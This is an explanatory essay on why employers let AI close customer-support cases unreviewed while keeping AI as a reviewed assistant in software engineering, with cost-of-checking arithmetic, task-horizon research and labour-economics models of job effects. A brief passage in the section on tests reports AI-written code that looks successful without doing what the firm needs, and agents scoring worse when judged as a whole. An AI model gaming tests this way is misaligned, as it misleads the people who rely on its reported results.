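# Why AI took over customer support cases but began as an assistant in software engineering, and what this means for jobs

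## How AI entered support work and software work

Companies adopted generative AI, software that writes text or program code on request, in customer support and software engineering earlier than in most other occupations. From 2024, some companies let it answer customers and close cases with no employee involved. In software engineering, it began as a tool that suggested code for a programmer to accept, change or reject.

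AI entered customer support much as it entered software engineering, as an assistant. Around 2020, early language-model tools suggested replies to support employees, who decided what to send. The difference between the two occupations is how soon employers moved beyond assistance.

### Inside a support centre

The unit of work in support is the case, also called a ticket or a contact, which covers one customer's problem from first message to close. Most centres sort cases by difficulty. HelpSquad, which sells outsourced support, describes the usual system of tiers, in which each problem goes to the lowest tier able to solve it. Tier 0 is self-service, such as help pages and automated menus. Tier 1 is the frontline staff, tier 2 handles deeper technical or account problems, and tier 3 brings in people who know the product itself. Moving a case to a higher tier is called escalation.

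The customer support industry calls its frontline workers agents, but AI companies use the same word for software that acts on its own, so "representative" is the clearer word for the person. Arizona State University's career guide *Customer Service Representatives* puts the number of these jobs in the United States at 2.68 million and describes the work as giving "basic or scripted information in response to routine inquiries". According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, the job usually requires a high school diploma, and new staff get short training on the job.

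Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, runs this kind of operation and receives about 400,000 requests a day for chats about returns, refunds, repairs and similar issues, according to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot responds first, looks up the order and offers a solution from a fixed set of actions. If that fails, the customer can move to a representative in the same chat window. The representative, who often has several chats open at once, sees the customer's order history and can search a knowledge base, which holds ready-made replies and the standard procedure for each kind of problem.

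Managers in this industry watch the clock. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the support staff of a large American business-software company and list three standard measures. Average handle time is how long a representative takes to finish a chat, and at this company it was around 40 minutes, because much of each chat went on working out what was wrong. The resolution rate is the share of conversations that the representative resolves. The net promoter score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the representative, minus the percentage who would not. Bonuses, mostly for chats per hour and resolution rate, made up an estimated 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. (Applied to AI, "resolution rate" means the share of cases the system closes without a person, and companies differ a good deal in what they count as closed.)

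Companies also contract out much of the work, often to other countries. The software company used contractors alongside its own staff, and 89 percent of the representatives in the sample worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 percent of contact-centre staff leave each year and that each departure costs the employer $10,000 to $20,000.

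### Inside a software team

A software project has no single unit as clearly defined as a support case. *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes work that runs through many stages. Developers find out what users need, design a program to meet that need and plan how its parts will fit together. They may then write the code themselves, although the Bureau says this is "not their primary responsibility", or give their designs to programmers, whom it treats as a separate occupation. Testers look for faults, the team releases the program, and developers spend years repairing and upgrading it.

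The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2025, with median pay of $135,980. Median pay for customer service representatives was $39,680 in 2023, less than a third of that.

Code review takes place between writing and release, when a colleague inspects a change before it joins the shared program. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) followed ten people in one company's tools department, in teams of two to seven developers. They spent about four hours a week on review on average, with a range of 45 minutes to ten hours.

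Estimates of how much of their week developers spend writing code depend heavily on how researchers ask. Microsoft developers who answered the survey behind *Time Warp* (2025) put coding at about 11 percent of their time, slightly less than meetings and communication, with debugging (finding and fixing faults) at 9 percent and code review at 5. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) put writing code at 29 percent and debugging and running tests at another 24 percent. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) gathers several such estimates, including 16 percent from each of two industry surveys and more than 60 percent from a source that counts debugging and tidying old code as coding.

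Developers spend most of their week on work other than writing new code, so a tool that wrote every line would leave most of that week unchanged. But AI can also debug and test, which makes the share of time spent writing new code a poor guide to how much of the work AI might eventually do.

### Assistance, end-to-end handling and whole-job automation

A task is one piece of work, such as explaining a refund policy or writing a test. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do, and an occupation is all the jobs of one kind.

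With assistance, AI suggests or drafts, and a person decides and remains responsible for the result. With end-to-end handling, AI completes a case or piece of work without a person checking it before it takes effect. With whole-job automation, AI does enough of a job's tasks that the employer no longer needs the position.

Whether AI assists with work or handles it end to end depends on whether a person checks the result before it is used, and has little to do with how much of the work the AI does. A coding agent, a system that takes an instruction, edits files, runs tests and returns a finished change, may work for hours unattended, but it is still assisting if a developer reviews the change before it joins the program. A chatbot that tells a customer where a parcel is does far less, but it handles the case end to end because nobody checks the answer before the customer sees it.

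### Four claims that people confuse

People who say that AI "took over" support may mean that AI does a task, that AI closes a case, that an employer removes a position, or that an occupation shrinks. Each claim needs its own evidence, because each can be true without the next one being true.

When a customer wants a refund, a system that drafts a correct reply has completed one task. To close the case, a system or a person must also check the order and pay the refund, and the customer must not return the next day with the same complaint. For this reason, Ni and colleagues counted customers who returned with the same issue within three days, which is a stricter test than whether the chat ended.

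Most of the confusion comes from inferring job losses from the share of cases AI resolves. Suppose a support centre receives 10,000 cases a week. 4,000 are easy and take a representative 5 minutes each, while 6,000 are harder and take 15, for a total of 110,000 minutes of work. If AI closes every easy case, the company can truthfully announce that AI resolves 40 percent of its cases, but the staff's work has fallen by only 20,000 minutes, or 18 percent. If the number of harder cases then grows by 22 percent, the representatives are about as busy as they were at the start.

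Something similar seems to have happened in many centres. The research company Gartner surveyed 321 heads of customer service in October 2025. Only 20 percent had reduced staffing because of AI, while 55 percent had stable staffing and were handling more customers (Gartner, 2025).

Employers can also remove positions without dismissing anyone. In a later Gartner survey (2026), 63 percent of service leaders were gradually reducing frontline headcount by not replacing people who leave. High turnover makes this easy. If 60 percent of staff leave in a year, about 5 percent leave each month, so the centre in the example could cut 18 percent of its positions in under four months without layoffs. Those who lose out are mostly people who would have been hired next.

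An occupation shrinks only when its total employment across all employers falls. Klarna, a payments company, and Salesforce, which sells business software, have made well-known statements about AI and their own support work, but one company can cut jobs while another hires. Company headcounts and American payroll figures also leave out overseas contractors, so neither changes when an American company needs fewer contractors in Manila.

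### From suggested replies to agents, 2020 to 2026

The software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied introduced its AI tool mainly between the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT family of language models, followed each chat and showed the representative suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Customers saw these only if the representative sent them. The tool made no suggestion where it had too little training data. On the average team, the share of representatives with access rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to about 70 percent in January 2021.

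Programmers got their counterpart a few months later. On 29 June 2021, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, opened a technical preview of Copilot, "a new AI pair programmer" (GitHub, 2021). Copilot was a coding assistant, a tool that proposes code while a programmer writes. It could suggest a line or an entire function (a named block of code that does one thing). *Grounded Copilot* (2022) describes a programmer starting to type and pausing for a second, after which a suggestion appears in grey at the cursor. The programmer presses the tab key to accept it.

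The phrase "pair programmer" refers to a practice that software teams took up in the 1990s, in which two programmers share one computer. The driver types the code, while the navigator reviews it, helps to plan and suggests alternatives. They swap roles from time to time. In *Is AI the better programming partner?*, Ma, Wu and Koedinger (2023) asked how closely programming with AI resembles this practice. A Copilot user does both jobs, typing one moment and inspecting a suggestion the next, although some people had cast Copilot as the driver because it produces the code. Human pairs spend about a third of their time mainly on communication. Copilot users in one study that Ma and colleagues cite spent a similar share of their time interacting with the tool, with about 22 percent going to thinking about and verifying suggestions and 12 percent to writing prompts. But a Copilot user has no second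 person to verify the answer with. *Rethinking Software Engineering in the Foundation Model Era* (2024) more bluntly calls copilots "code completion systems at heart".

That description seems right for the early product. GitHub itself called Copilot an assistant, not a substitute for programmers, in a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried in April 2024. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, expected teams' procedures to keep carelessly accepted code out of finished products. In a study that GitHub funded, developers accepted only 27 percent of Copilot's suggestions.

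By then support was already changing. Older chatbots, like the one at Taobao, chose from a fixed set of actions, but from 2024 companies began to let language models handle the conversation. Sierra, a start-up that sells AI for answering customers directly, launched in February 2024 and was earning $100 million a year within seven quarters, according to the website New Bearings. AI also continued to assist human representatives. Alibaba had built a tool in 2023 that drafted messages for its representatives, who worked behind a chatbot that dealt with customers on its own.

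Developers of AI for software engineering were also trying to make it autonomous in the same months. The Bloomberg report mentions Cognition AI, a start-up working on an assistant that could handle software projects by itself, and an open-source engineering agent from Princeton University. The idea of handing whole tasks to AI therefore reached both occupations at about the same time, but employers acted on it sooner in customer support.

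Coding agents came into wide use from 2025. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, first surveyed its users about AI tools in 2023, when 44 percent used them. By 2025, 79 percent did. That year's survey was also the first to ask about agents. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 31 percent of respondents used agents in 2025 and 59 percent did in a smaller poll in April 2026. The 2025 figure may be too high, because respondents named ChatGPT most often as their agent tool, and some may have been thinking of an ordinary chat window. Based on its 2024 and 2025 surveys, Stack Overflow judged that software engineering "remains predominantly assisted rather than autonomous".

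Support was further along in late 2026, but AI had not fully taken it over. In August, Talkdesk, which sells contact-centre software, published a survey in which 98 percent of organisations used AI somewhere in their dealings with customers. The Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience faster than they can make* (2026) reports that only 15 percent had AI agents connected across departments to resolve a customer's need from start to finish. Talkdesk has an interest in that gap because it sells products to close it, and its definition is demanding. A company whose AI answers delivery questions on its own but cannot reach the billing department's systems would presumably fall outside the 15 percent, even though its AI closes cases every day.

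## Why a support case could be left to AI and a code change could not

A company that lets AI answer customers without review accepts that some answers may be wrong, because it expects that reading every answer first would cost more than the mistakes this would prevent. For a code change, the mistakes that review would prevent cost more than the review, even if AI is equally good at both kinds of work.

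### When a human check is worth its cost

Suppose AI gets a share *e* of its answers wrong, and each wrong answer costs the company *L* once it takes effect. With no check, the company loses e × L per answer on average. Now suppose an employee reads every answer first, which costs *k* per answer and catches a share *d* of the errors. The company still loses e × (1 − d) × L on the errors the employee misses. The check prevents a loss of e × d × L, so it saves money only if this is greater than k.

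The figures below are illustrations, not measurements.

| | Support answer | Code change |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 5% |
| Loss from an error (L) | $20 | $5,000 |
| Share of errors a check catches (d) | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of a check (k) | $3 | $60 |
| Loss a check prevents (e × d × L) | $0.80 | $200 |
| Error rate at which a check breaks even | 18.75% | 1.5% |

Reading each support answer costs $3 and prevents 80 cents of losses, so the company saves money by skipping this check. Reviewing each code change costs $60 but prevents $200 of losses, so the review is worth its cost. AI makes mistakes equally often in both columns, but a mistake in code costs 250 times as much as one in a support answer, while checking code costs only 20 times as much.

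The bottom row may explain why support also began with assistance. If an early language model got 30 percent of its answers wrong, having an employee read each answer would have cost $3 and prevented an average of $4.80 in losses, so it made sense to let employees decide what to send. Once models got fewer than about 19 in 100 answers wrong, checking cost more than it saved. For code, errors have to fall to 1.5 in 100 before checking stops being worth the cost. Early Copilot users accepted only 27 percent of its suggestions. Many of the other 73 percent were probably unwanted rather than wrong, but that share is still far above 1.5 percent.

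*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) makes the arithmetic more realistic by including the work of correcting an error. In its model, a worker who finds a mistake must redo the task. If redoing a support answer costs $10, catching a $20 error saves only $10, and the check is worth 40 cents. If redoing a code change costs $500, the check is still worth $180. The worker also chooses how hard to look for errors. Glaring errors are easy to find, while subtle ones may require repeating the calculation or asking an expert.

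A company can also choose which cases employees check. GetWidget's *Customer Support Automation*, a guide from a firm that builds automated support systems, recommends sorting requests into three groups before writing any code. AI alone answers questions about order status and shipping. In less certain cases, it drafts a reply for an employee to edit. Large refunds, account closures and legal matters go straight to a person, because a wrong answer there costs far more than $20 and can lead to a lawsuit.

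How much checking this kind of sorting saves depends on whether anyone can tell the risky answers from the safe ones. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured this for six kinds of document work in financial services, using four families of models. When a tool's output came with no stated confidence, people had to review all of it. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence in each item, people could review 49 percent and keep the remaining errors within 1 percent, in 17 of 20 set-ups. But when the models summarised real fund documents, their stated confidence barely distinguished correct output from incorrect output. Sorting by type of request looks safer because it relies on the company's knowledge of how much harm a mistake would do, rather than on the model's stated confidence.

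### Set-up cost and volume

Before AI can close any cases, a company has to connect it to the order system, decide what it may do and test it. If that costs $500,000 (another illustrative figure), it adds 50 cents per case for a company with a million cases and $100 per case for one with 5,000. Taobao handles 400,000 requests a day, or a million in two and a half days.

High volume is also why large companies had chatbots long before language models. According to Sacra's *LLM Agents Democratize SaaS Support*, which draws on an interview with executives of the support-software company Intercom, the old bots took weeks to script and needed constant upkeep. The expense was worthwhile only where questions were numerous and repetitive. A typical business-software company had fewer and more varied questions, so it never recovered the cost. Language models could answer from help pages the company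 had already written. They cut both set-up costs and error rates, so companies with much smaller volumes could now consider having AI handle cases from start to finish.

In software, a company that wanted AI to change its program unaided would have had to pay to teach it about that program, then spread this set-up cost over perhaps a few thousand changes, hardly any two of them alike. Copilot avoided most of the cost because GitHub sold the same product to everybody and each programmer supplied the knowledge of the local code. Set-up costs therefore favoured having AI handle whole cases in a large support centre and assist programmers in a software team.

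Some software work does come in bulk, and AI took on much more of that work early. In *toil and labor markets*, the investor Tunguz quotes Amazon's report that its AI system Q had moved more than 30,000 applications to a newer version of the programming language Java within a few months. Amazon estimated that this saved 4,500 years of developers' work, though it sells Q and so had reason to choose a flattering number. Upgrading 30,000 applications in much the same way is more like answering 30,000 questions about parcels than designing a new product.

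### Reliability over many steps

If AI gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and one failed step spoils the result, it will complete a five-step task about 95 percent of the time (0.99^5) and a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). Telling a customer where a parcel is might take five steps, including identifying the customer, finding the order and reading its status. Adding a feature to a large program can easily take 100.

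Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that real test results fitted fairly well with a simple assumption, that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. The results came from METR, a research organisation that gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human experts need for the same ones. If the risk is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time at a one-day task would succeed a quarter of the time at a two-day task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the model should succeed half the time. In Ord's account, the length of task a model can do with 99 percent reliability is about one seventieth of that horizon.

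GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50 percent horizon of about four minutes. A seventieth of that is between three and four seconds, roughly the time it takes to type a short line of code. A tool with that record could usefully finish a programmer's line, but nobody could sensibly let it do a day's work unsupervised.

Multiplying success rates step by step assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on sequences of requests to simulated business systems, where later requests could depend on earlier ones. Excluding chains that no model could pass, the models completed 93 percent of single subtasks and 74 percent of 20-subtask chains. Across the chains, success was 33 percentage points higher than multiplying the separate rates predicts. The 37 percent figure is therefore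 probably too pessimistic for many real tasks.

Other experiments also suggest that models make more mistakes on long tasks. The models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) were almost perfect at looking up a number or adding two numbers, but when they had to do both repeatedly and keep a running total, their accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two models the same opening steps as part of either a shorter task or one twice as long. The models did those steps less accurately in the longer task. This seems to be mostly because its prompt contained longer lists.

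Ord has since changed his mind about the constant risk. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. With Hamilton's typical values, the 99 percent horizon is roughly a thousandth of the 50 percent horizon, but a rival curve that fits the data about equally well makes it 20 times longer. Zhao shows that neither curve can establish how the risk changes within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same decline. In all of this work, long tasks fail more often than short ones. But it remains very uncertain how short a task must be before AI is 99 percent reliable, and an employer would want to know that before removing the check.

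Support largely escapes the problem because its cases are separate. METR makes the point with mathematics problems: solving 1,000 one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. A million support cases are likewise a short task done a million times. If AI misreads one delivery date, the next customer's answer is no worse for it. In a program, other developers may build on a faulty function for months before anyone notices, and then they must repair their own work too. (Not every support case is short, of course, as the 40-minute chats at the business-software company show.)

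### What else made support easy to hand over

Support centres had already written down much of their work. They gave new staff short training and a knowledge base of standard replies, because the same questions came up every day and many staff would soon leave. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, call this codified knowledge, which people can teach from documents, and contrast it with tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. They suggest that generative AI is especially good at using codified knowledge.

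Software also has plenty of codified knowledge, including excellent manuals for programming languages. But a developer also needs to know why a colleague wrote a strange function four years ago and what will break if it is removed. That knowledge is scattered across files, old conversations and people's heads. METR compares its test tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer because most real work depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with the code. A 2025 conference talk, summarised by AI Engineer, describes a team building a tool to repair faulty connections between apps. The team first shadowed the engineers and support staff who did the repairs. A large part of the cost came before anyone wrote code, while people gathered documentation and reports and worked out what had gone wrong.

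Support centres also had somewhere to send a failed case. Tier 1 staff already passed problems to tier 2, so a company could have AI take cases before tier 1 and leave the existing tiers in place. *Narrative Violation*, a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, presents data from Pylon, which sells support software to companies with business customers. In that data, when AI tried to help and then handed the case over, the employee needed fewer messages than employees working without AI. Those cases may have been easier, but at least the failed attempts do not seem to have created extra work. A half-finished code change often does, because the developer who takes it over must first work out what the AI was trying to do.

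Managers could also see how much they would save. Live contacts by phone, chat or email cost an average of $8.01 each in 2019, against about 10 cents for self-service, according to Gartner (2019). Moncus (2024), in *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs*, reported for Gartner that by 2024 the median was $13.50 for a contact with a person and $1.84 for self-service. Sacra's *Customer Support Ground Zero for AI* gives this simple comparison as the main reason AI reached support first. Intercom charged 99 cents for each case its AI resolved, down from $1.90, according to Sacra's *Customer Support Shifts From Staffing to Product*.

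At those prices, moving an average case from a person to AI saves $12.51, and a $500,000 set-up pays for itself after about 40,000 cases. But AI takes the easy cases, and if those need half the usual time, each saves $5.76 and the company needs nearly 87,000. A support manager could do this sum on one sheet of paper and could also work out the effect of adding a human check. With the error figures from the table, an unchecked AI answer costs $1.99 including the expected loss from mistakes, and a checked one costs $4.19. A software manager had no accepted price for a code change, so could not have done the same sum with any confidence.

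Companies had already outsourced much of their support work. An employer that outsources support has described the work in a contract, agreed how to measure it and given outsiders access to its procedures. It can buy fewer hours when the contract comes up for renewal, without dismissing its own staff. Sacra reports that Sierra and its rival Decagon often replace outsourced labour. But outsourcing alone cannot explain much of the difference, since companies also outsource a lot of programming.

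Offshoring also weakens the case for AI in one respect, because offshore representatives are cheap. Gartner (2026) predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case by 2030, more than many offshore representatives who serve consumers, because it expects suppliers to stop subsidising their prices and harder cases to need more computing. Intercom's price has fallen so far, but a company that pays $3 per case for offshore support has much less to gain from AI than one that pays $13.50.

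High staff turnover, like the high price of contacts, gave support centres a reason to use AI. At the industry's estimated turnover of 60 percent, a centre spends $6,000 to $12,000 a year to keep each position filled. Tunguz describes the ideal customer for an AI start-up as a manager hiring for rote work in a difficult labour market. A head of support with 50 vacancies fits that description much better than a head of engineering does.

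Support staff use whatever software their managers buy, whereas programmers often choose their own tools. In 2021 a developer could add Copilot to an editor while the rest of the team carried on as before. People who choose their own tools tend to pick ones that make their work easier, and few would install one that released code without asking them. This explanation is plausible, but harder to document than prices or turnover.

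Finally, the company does not bear all the losses from its AI's mistakes in support. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund may spend an evening trying again, or give up and lose the money. Suppose a mistake costs the company $20 and the customer another $80. A $3 check that prevents $4 of their combined losses on average would be worth doing, but it would save the company only 80 cents. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the general point in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that skipping verification can be rational for a firm while other people carry the risk. Software users also bear some of the losses from bugs, but the company bears a larger share than it would in support, because its own developers have to find the fault and repair whatever depends on it.

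### If tests can check code, why did software not go first?

A serious objection to this explanation is that software has easy, automatic ways to check whether the work is right, which support almost entirely lacks. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many mistakes immediately. Developers also write tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the correct one. If people stayed involved because the work needed checking, software engineering should have stopped relying on human checks before support did.

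Griffith, an engineer with 35 years of experience, had expected AI to begin with work such as customer service, where being right 90 percent of the time still has value, and to reach programming last. In *Why Software Development Fell to AI First*, he now thinks he had it backwards, because an AI can write a function, run the tests, read the error message and try again with "no human in the loop". Billions of lines of public code were also available for training, and developers had spent decades making their environments easy to reproduce.

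The objection is right about how AI improves. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones, so a person or a computer has to check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this method drove the gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. The method works less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

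But tests help AI learn to write code more than they help a company release that code unread. The code change in the table has a 5 percent error rate. If tests catch 60 percent of the errors, 2 percent of changes are still wrong, and a review that costs $60 prevents $80 of losses, so it remains worthwhile. Tests have to catch more than 70 percent of the errors before the company should drop the review. That threshold assumes that the reviewer finds 80 percent of the remaining errors, but the errors that escape tests are probably the ones that people miss as well.

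Tests only catch mistakes that somebody thought to check for. A test can confirm that a program pays the right refund amount, but not that the company wanted to pay refunds in that situation. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives the example of code that appears to succeed without doing what the firm needs. The firm can add hidden tests so that the AI gains less from looking successful, but in the paper's model, doubling the intensity of verification quadruples its cost. In practice, METR found that the performance of AI agents dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

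Even with a perfect set of tests, someone would still have to decide what the program should do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calls this the cost of specification and argues that better checking does not remove it, since someone who can check whether an answer is correct may still not know what the correct answer is. The paper sorts work by how new it is and how far a computer can verify it. It classes routine bug fixes as work that AI can do alone, and standard reports, which are routine but hard to verify automatically, as work that a person must review.

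Support answers look much more like those reports than like bug fixes, so by this classification people should have kept reading them. Companies stopped anyway, without having found a good way to verify the answers. In the a16z data, some of the cases counted as resolved are ones where the customer gave up, and cases that only AI handled were twice as likely to get one or two stars out of five. The classification leaves out how much an employer loses when an answer is wrong. An employer that loses very little from each mistake can accept answers it cannot verify.

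Early Copilot did not run tests, so the programmer compiled the program, ran the tests and dealt with whatever went wrong. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products were ones whose output people could judge in seconds, such as chat, images and "short bursts of code". This fits Copilot well, since a developer could read one suggested line with almost no effort, and keeping a person involved added very little work.

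### Why coding agents came later

By 2025, software agents could open files across the code base themselves, run the tests and correct some of their own mistakes before a developer saw the result. They could also complete longer tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data that Ord first used, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, although its 80 percent horizon was only 15 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives 50 percent horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very rough, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks can also become more reliable without a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and reducing the error rate at each one.

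Automatic testing therefore mainly helps to explain the coding agents, because it helped to train the models and agents could use it while they worked. It explains little about the difference between support and software in 2021. That difference arose mostly because a wrong answer in support did little harm and each case stood alone. Even at a company with loyal, well-paid support staff, reading every AI answer would have cost more than it saved. However high its staff turnover, a company could not sensibly have released payment code that nobody had read. Turnover, outsourcing and known prices probably had more effect on how quickly employers adopted AI than on whether they could.

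Agents have not removed the reasons for reviewing code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the two companies. At 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

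A bigger change also takes longer to review, so when an agent does more work at once, both the cost of review and the possible loss rise. Where the possible loss is small, review may already cost more than it saves. If a mistake in an internal report would cost a company $1,000 instead of $5,000, a $60 review at the same error rate would prevent only $40 of losses, and the company would do better to release the change without reviewing it.

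## What economic theory says happens to jobs when tasks are automated

When AI does part of a job, the employer has staff time to spare. The employer can cut positions, serve more customers with the same staff, or have them do the rest of their work better. Which of these happens depends on more than which tasks AI can do, and economists have studied the other factors for more than twenty years.

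### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Much of this work builds on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. According to EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the model starts from the observation that technology rarely replaces a whole job. In the model, producing anything means completing a set of tasks, and an employer gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it for less. Automation moves a task from people to machines.

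When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work, which economists call displacement. Automation also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and the employer needs more people for the tasks machines still cannot do, which is called the productivity effect. Employers also create new tasks for people, sometimes because of the machines. In a support centre, AI that answers delivery questions displaces some representatives. If support then costs less, the company may offer it at night as well, which brings in more of the difficult cases that people still handle. Somebody also has the new task of keeping the help pages accurate, because the AI repeats whatever they contain.

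Whether employment rises or falls depends on the size of these effects, which the model does not specify. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) uses the model to interpret labour-market trends over the last several decades, for which data on the size of the effects already existed.

In most jobs, automating one task almost certainly affects how well or how quickly a person does the others. People often overlook this when they use the task model to predict that if AI can do 60 percent of a representative's tasks, 60 percent of the job will disappear. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that this treats tasks as separable, meaning that automating one has no effect on a person's performance of the rest.

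### When every task has to go well

In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task ruins the product however good the rest are. Suppose a job has two tasks, each with a quality between 0 and 1. If the first has a quality of 0.5, improving the second from 0.8 to 0.9 raises output by 0.05. If a machine takes over the first task and does it perfectly, the same improvement raises output by 0.10. The economist David Autor concluded in 2015 that automation raises the value of the remaining human steps when it makes other steps cheaper or more reliable, in a passage that appears in the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022).

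Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to the model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the hours spent on it. With an even split, each task has quality *q* and output is q^n. If the employer automates *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, the worker spreads the same hours over the other n − k tasks, and output becomes:

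θ^k × (q × n / (n − k))^(n − k)

In a job with four tasks and an eight-hour day, a worker who divides the time evenly spends two hours on each task. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend two hours and forty minutes on each of the other three, a third more than before. If the machine does its task as well as the worker did, output rises by a factor of (4/3)^3, or about 2.4. Output stays where it was even if the machine does the task only 42 percent as well. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Because of it, a worker's income can rise while machines take over more of the job.

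A factor of 2.4 is implausibly high for most real jobs, because a developer who spends a third longer on a design will rarely make it a third better. If quality rises only with the square root of the time spent, output still goes up by 54 percent, and the machine has to be about 65 percent as good as the worker to break even. This gain is why Gans and Goldfarb expect exposure measures, which add up tasks one at a time, to overstate job losses.

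Workers have this protection only while some tasks are left for them to do. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If it is the last task people do in a job, the employer saves the whole wage bill. If 19 others remain, the employer still has to pay people to do them, so it has much less reason to spend the money. Jobs with few tasks are therefore more attractive to automate. One reader of the essay replied that jobs with many tasks might then disappear abruptly. Employers would wait until technology developed elsewhere could do all but one or two of the tasks, then automate the rest, and workers who had been growing more valuable would suddenly be unnecessary. Gans and Goldfarb's model also produces such jumps, because automating several tasks together can be profitable even when automating any one of them alone is not.

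A tier 1 representative does fewer kinds of tasks than a developer, so by this argument support is the better target for automation. But I think another difference matters more.

The qualities of the tasks within one piece of work multiply, so doing one task well makes it more valuable to do the others well. A new feature, for example, fails unless its design, code and tests are all good. Support cases are separate pieces of work whose values add up, so a correct answer to a billing dispute is worth no more when AI handles every delivery question. The O-ring effect therefore protects developers better than representatives, as long as AI takes over parts of a developer's projects but whole cases from representatives.

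Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a bottleneck of this kind in software. They used work records from 718 companies and compared those that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, developers added 30 percent more lines of code. The number of finished pieces of work did not clearly rise, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. (Narayanan and Kapoor, in an analysis that Willison (2026) quotes, place the bottlenecks in deciding what to build and in verifying and answering for the result.)

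### Which tasks an employer can split off

The O-ring model takes the tasks in a job as given, but employers choose them. Dividing work more finely lets people specialise, but somebody then has to fit the pieces together. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) explains that job boundaries reflect both the gains from specialising and the need to coordinate. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* retells an extreme example from the economist Luis Garicano, in which a historian who specialised in 13 May 1775 would spend all day consulting the specialists in 12 May and 14 May.

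*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or do that task alone while the person does the other. If separating the tasks costs little, they form a weak bundle. AI then takes over one task and the job narrows, which hurts workers if demand for the product does not grow much. If separating them is expensive, they form a strong bundle, and AI improves the work of a person who still provides the whole service.

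Travel agents had a weak bundle of tasks. Garicano's *The task is not the job* reports that US employment of travel agents is more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000, because customers could easily book flights without them. The remaining agents sell planning and advice, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Accountants have a stronger bundle because the person who interprets the tax rules also signs the accounts and carries the legal risk.

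Garicano argues that bundles are stronger when nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need, when doing one task makes a person better at another, and when it is hard to tell whose work caused a failure. The first condition seems to make the bundle in customer support stronger than one might expect, because a routine question about a bug can turn into a much harder problem with the customer's account. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised model for two years. The company still relied on people to notice what customers left unsaid and to avoid exchanges that would end up on social media. A senior manager there said that separating this work from the routine work would mean too much switching between AI and people.

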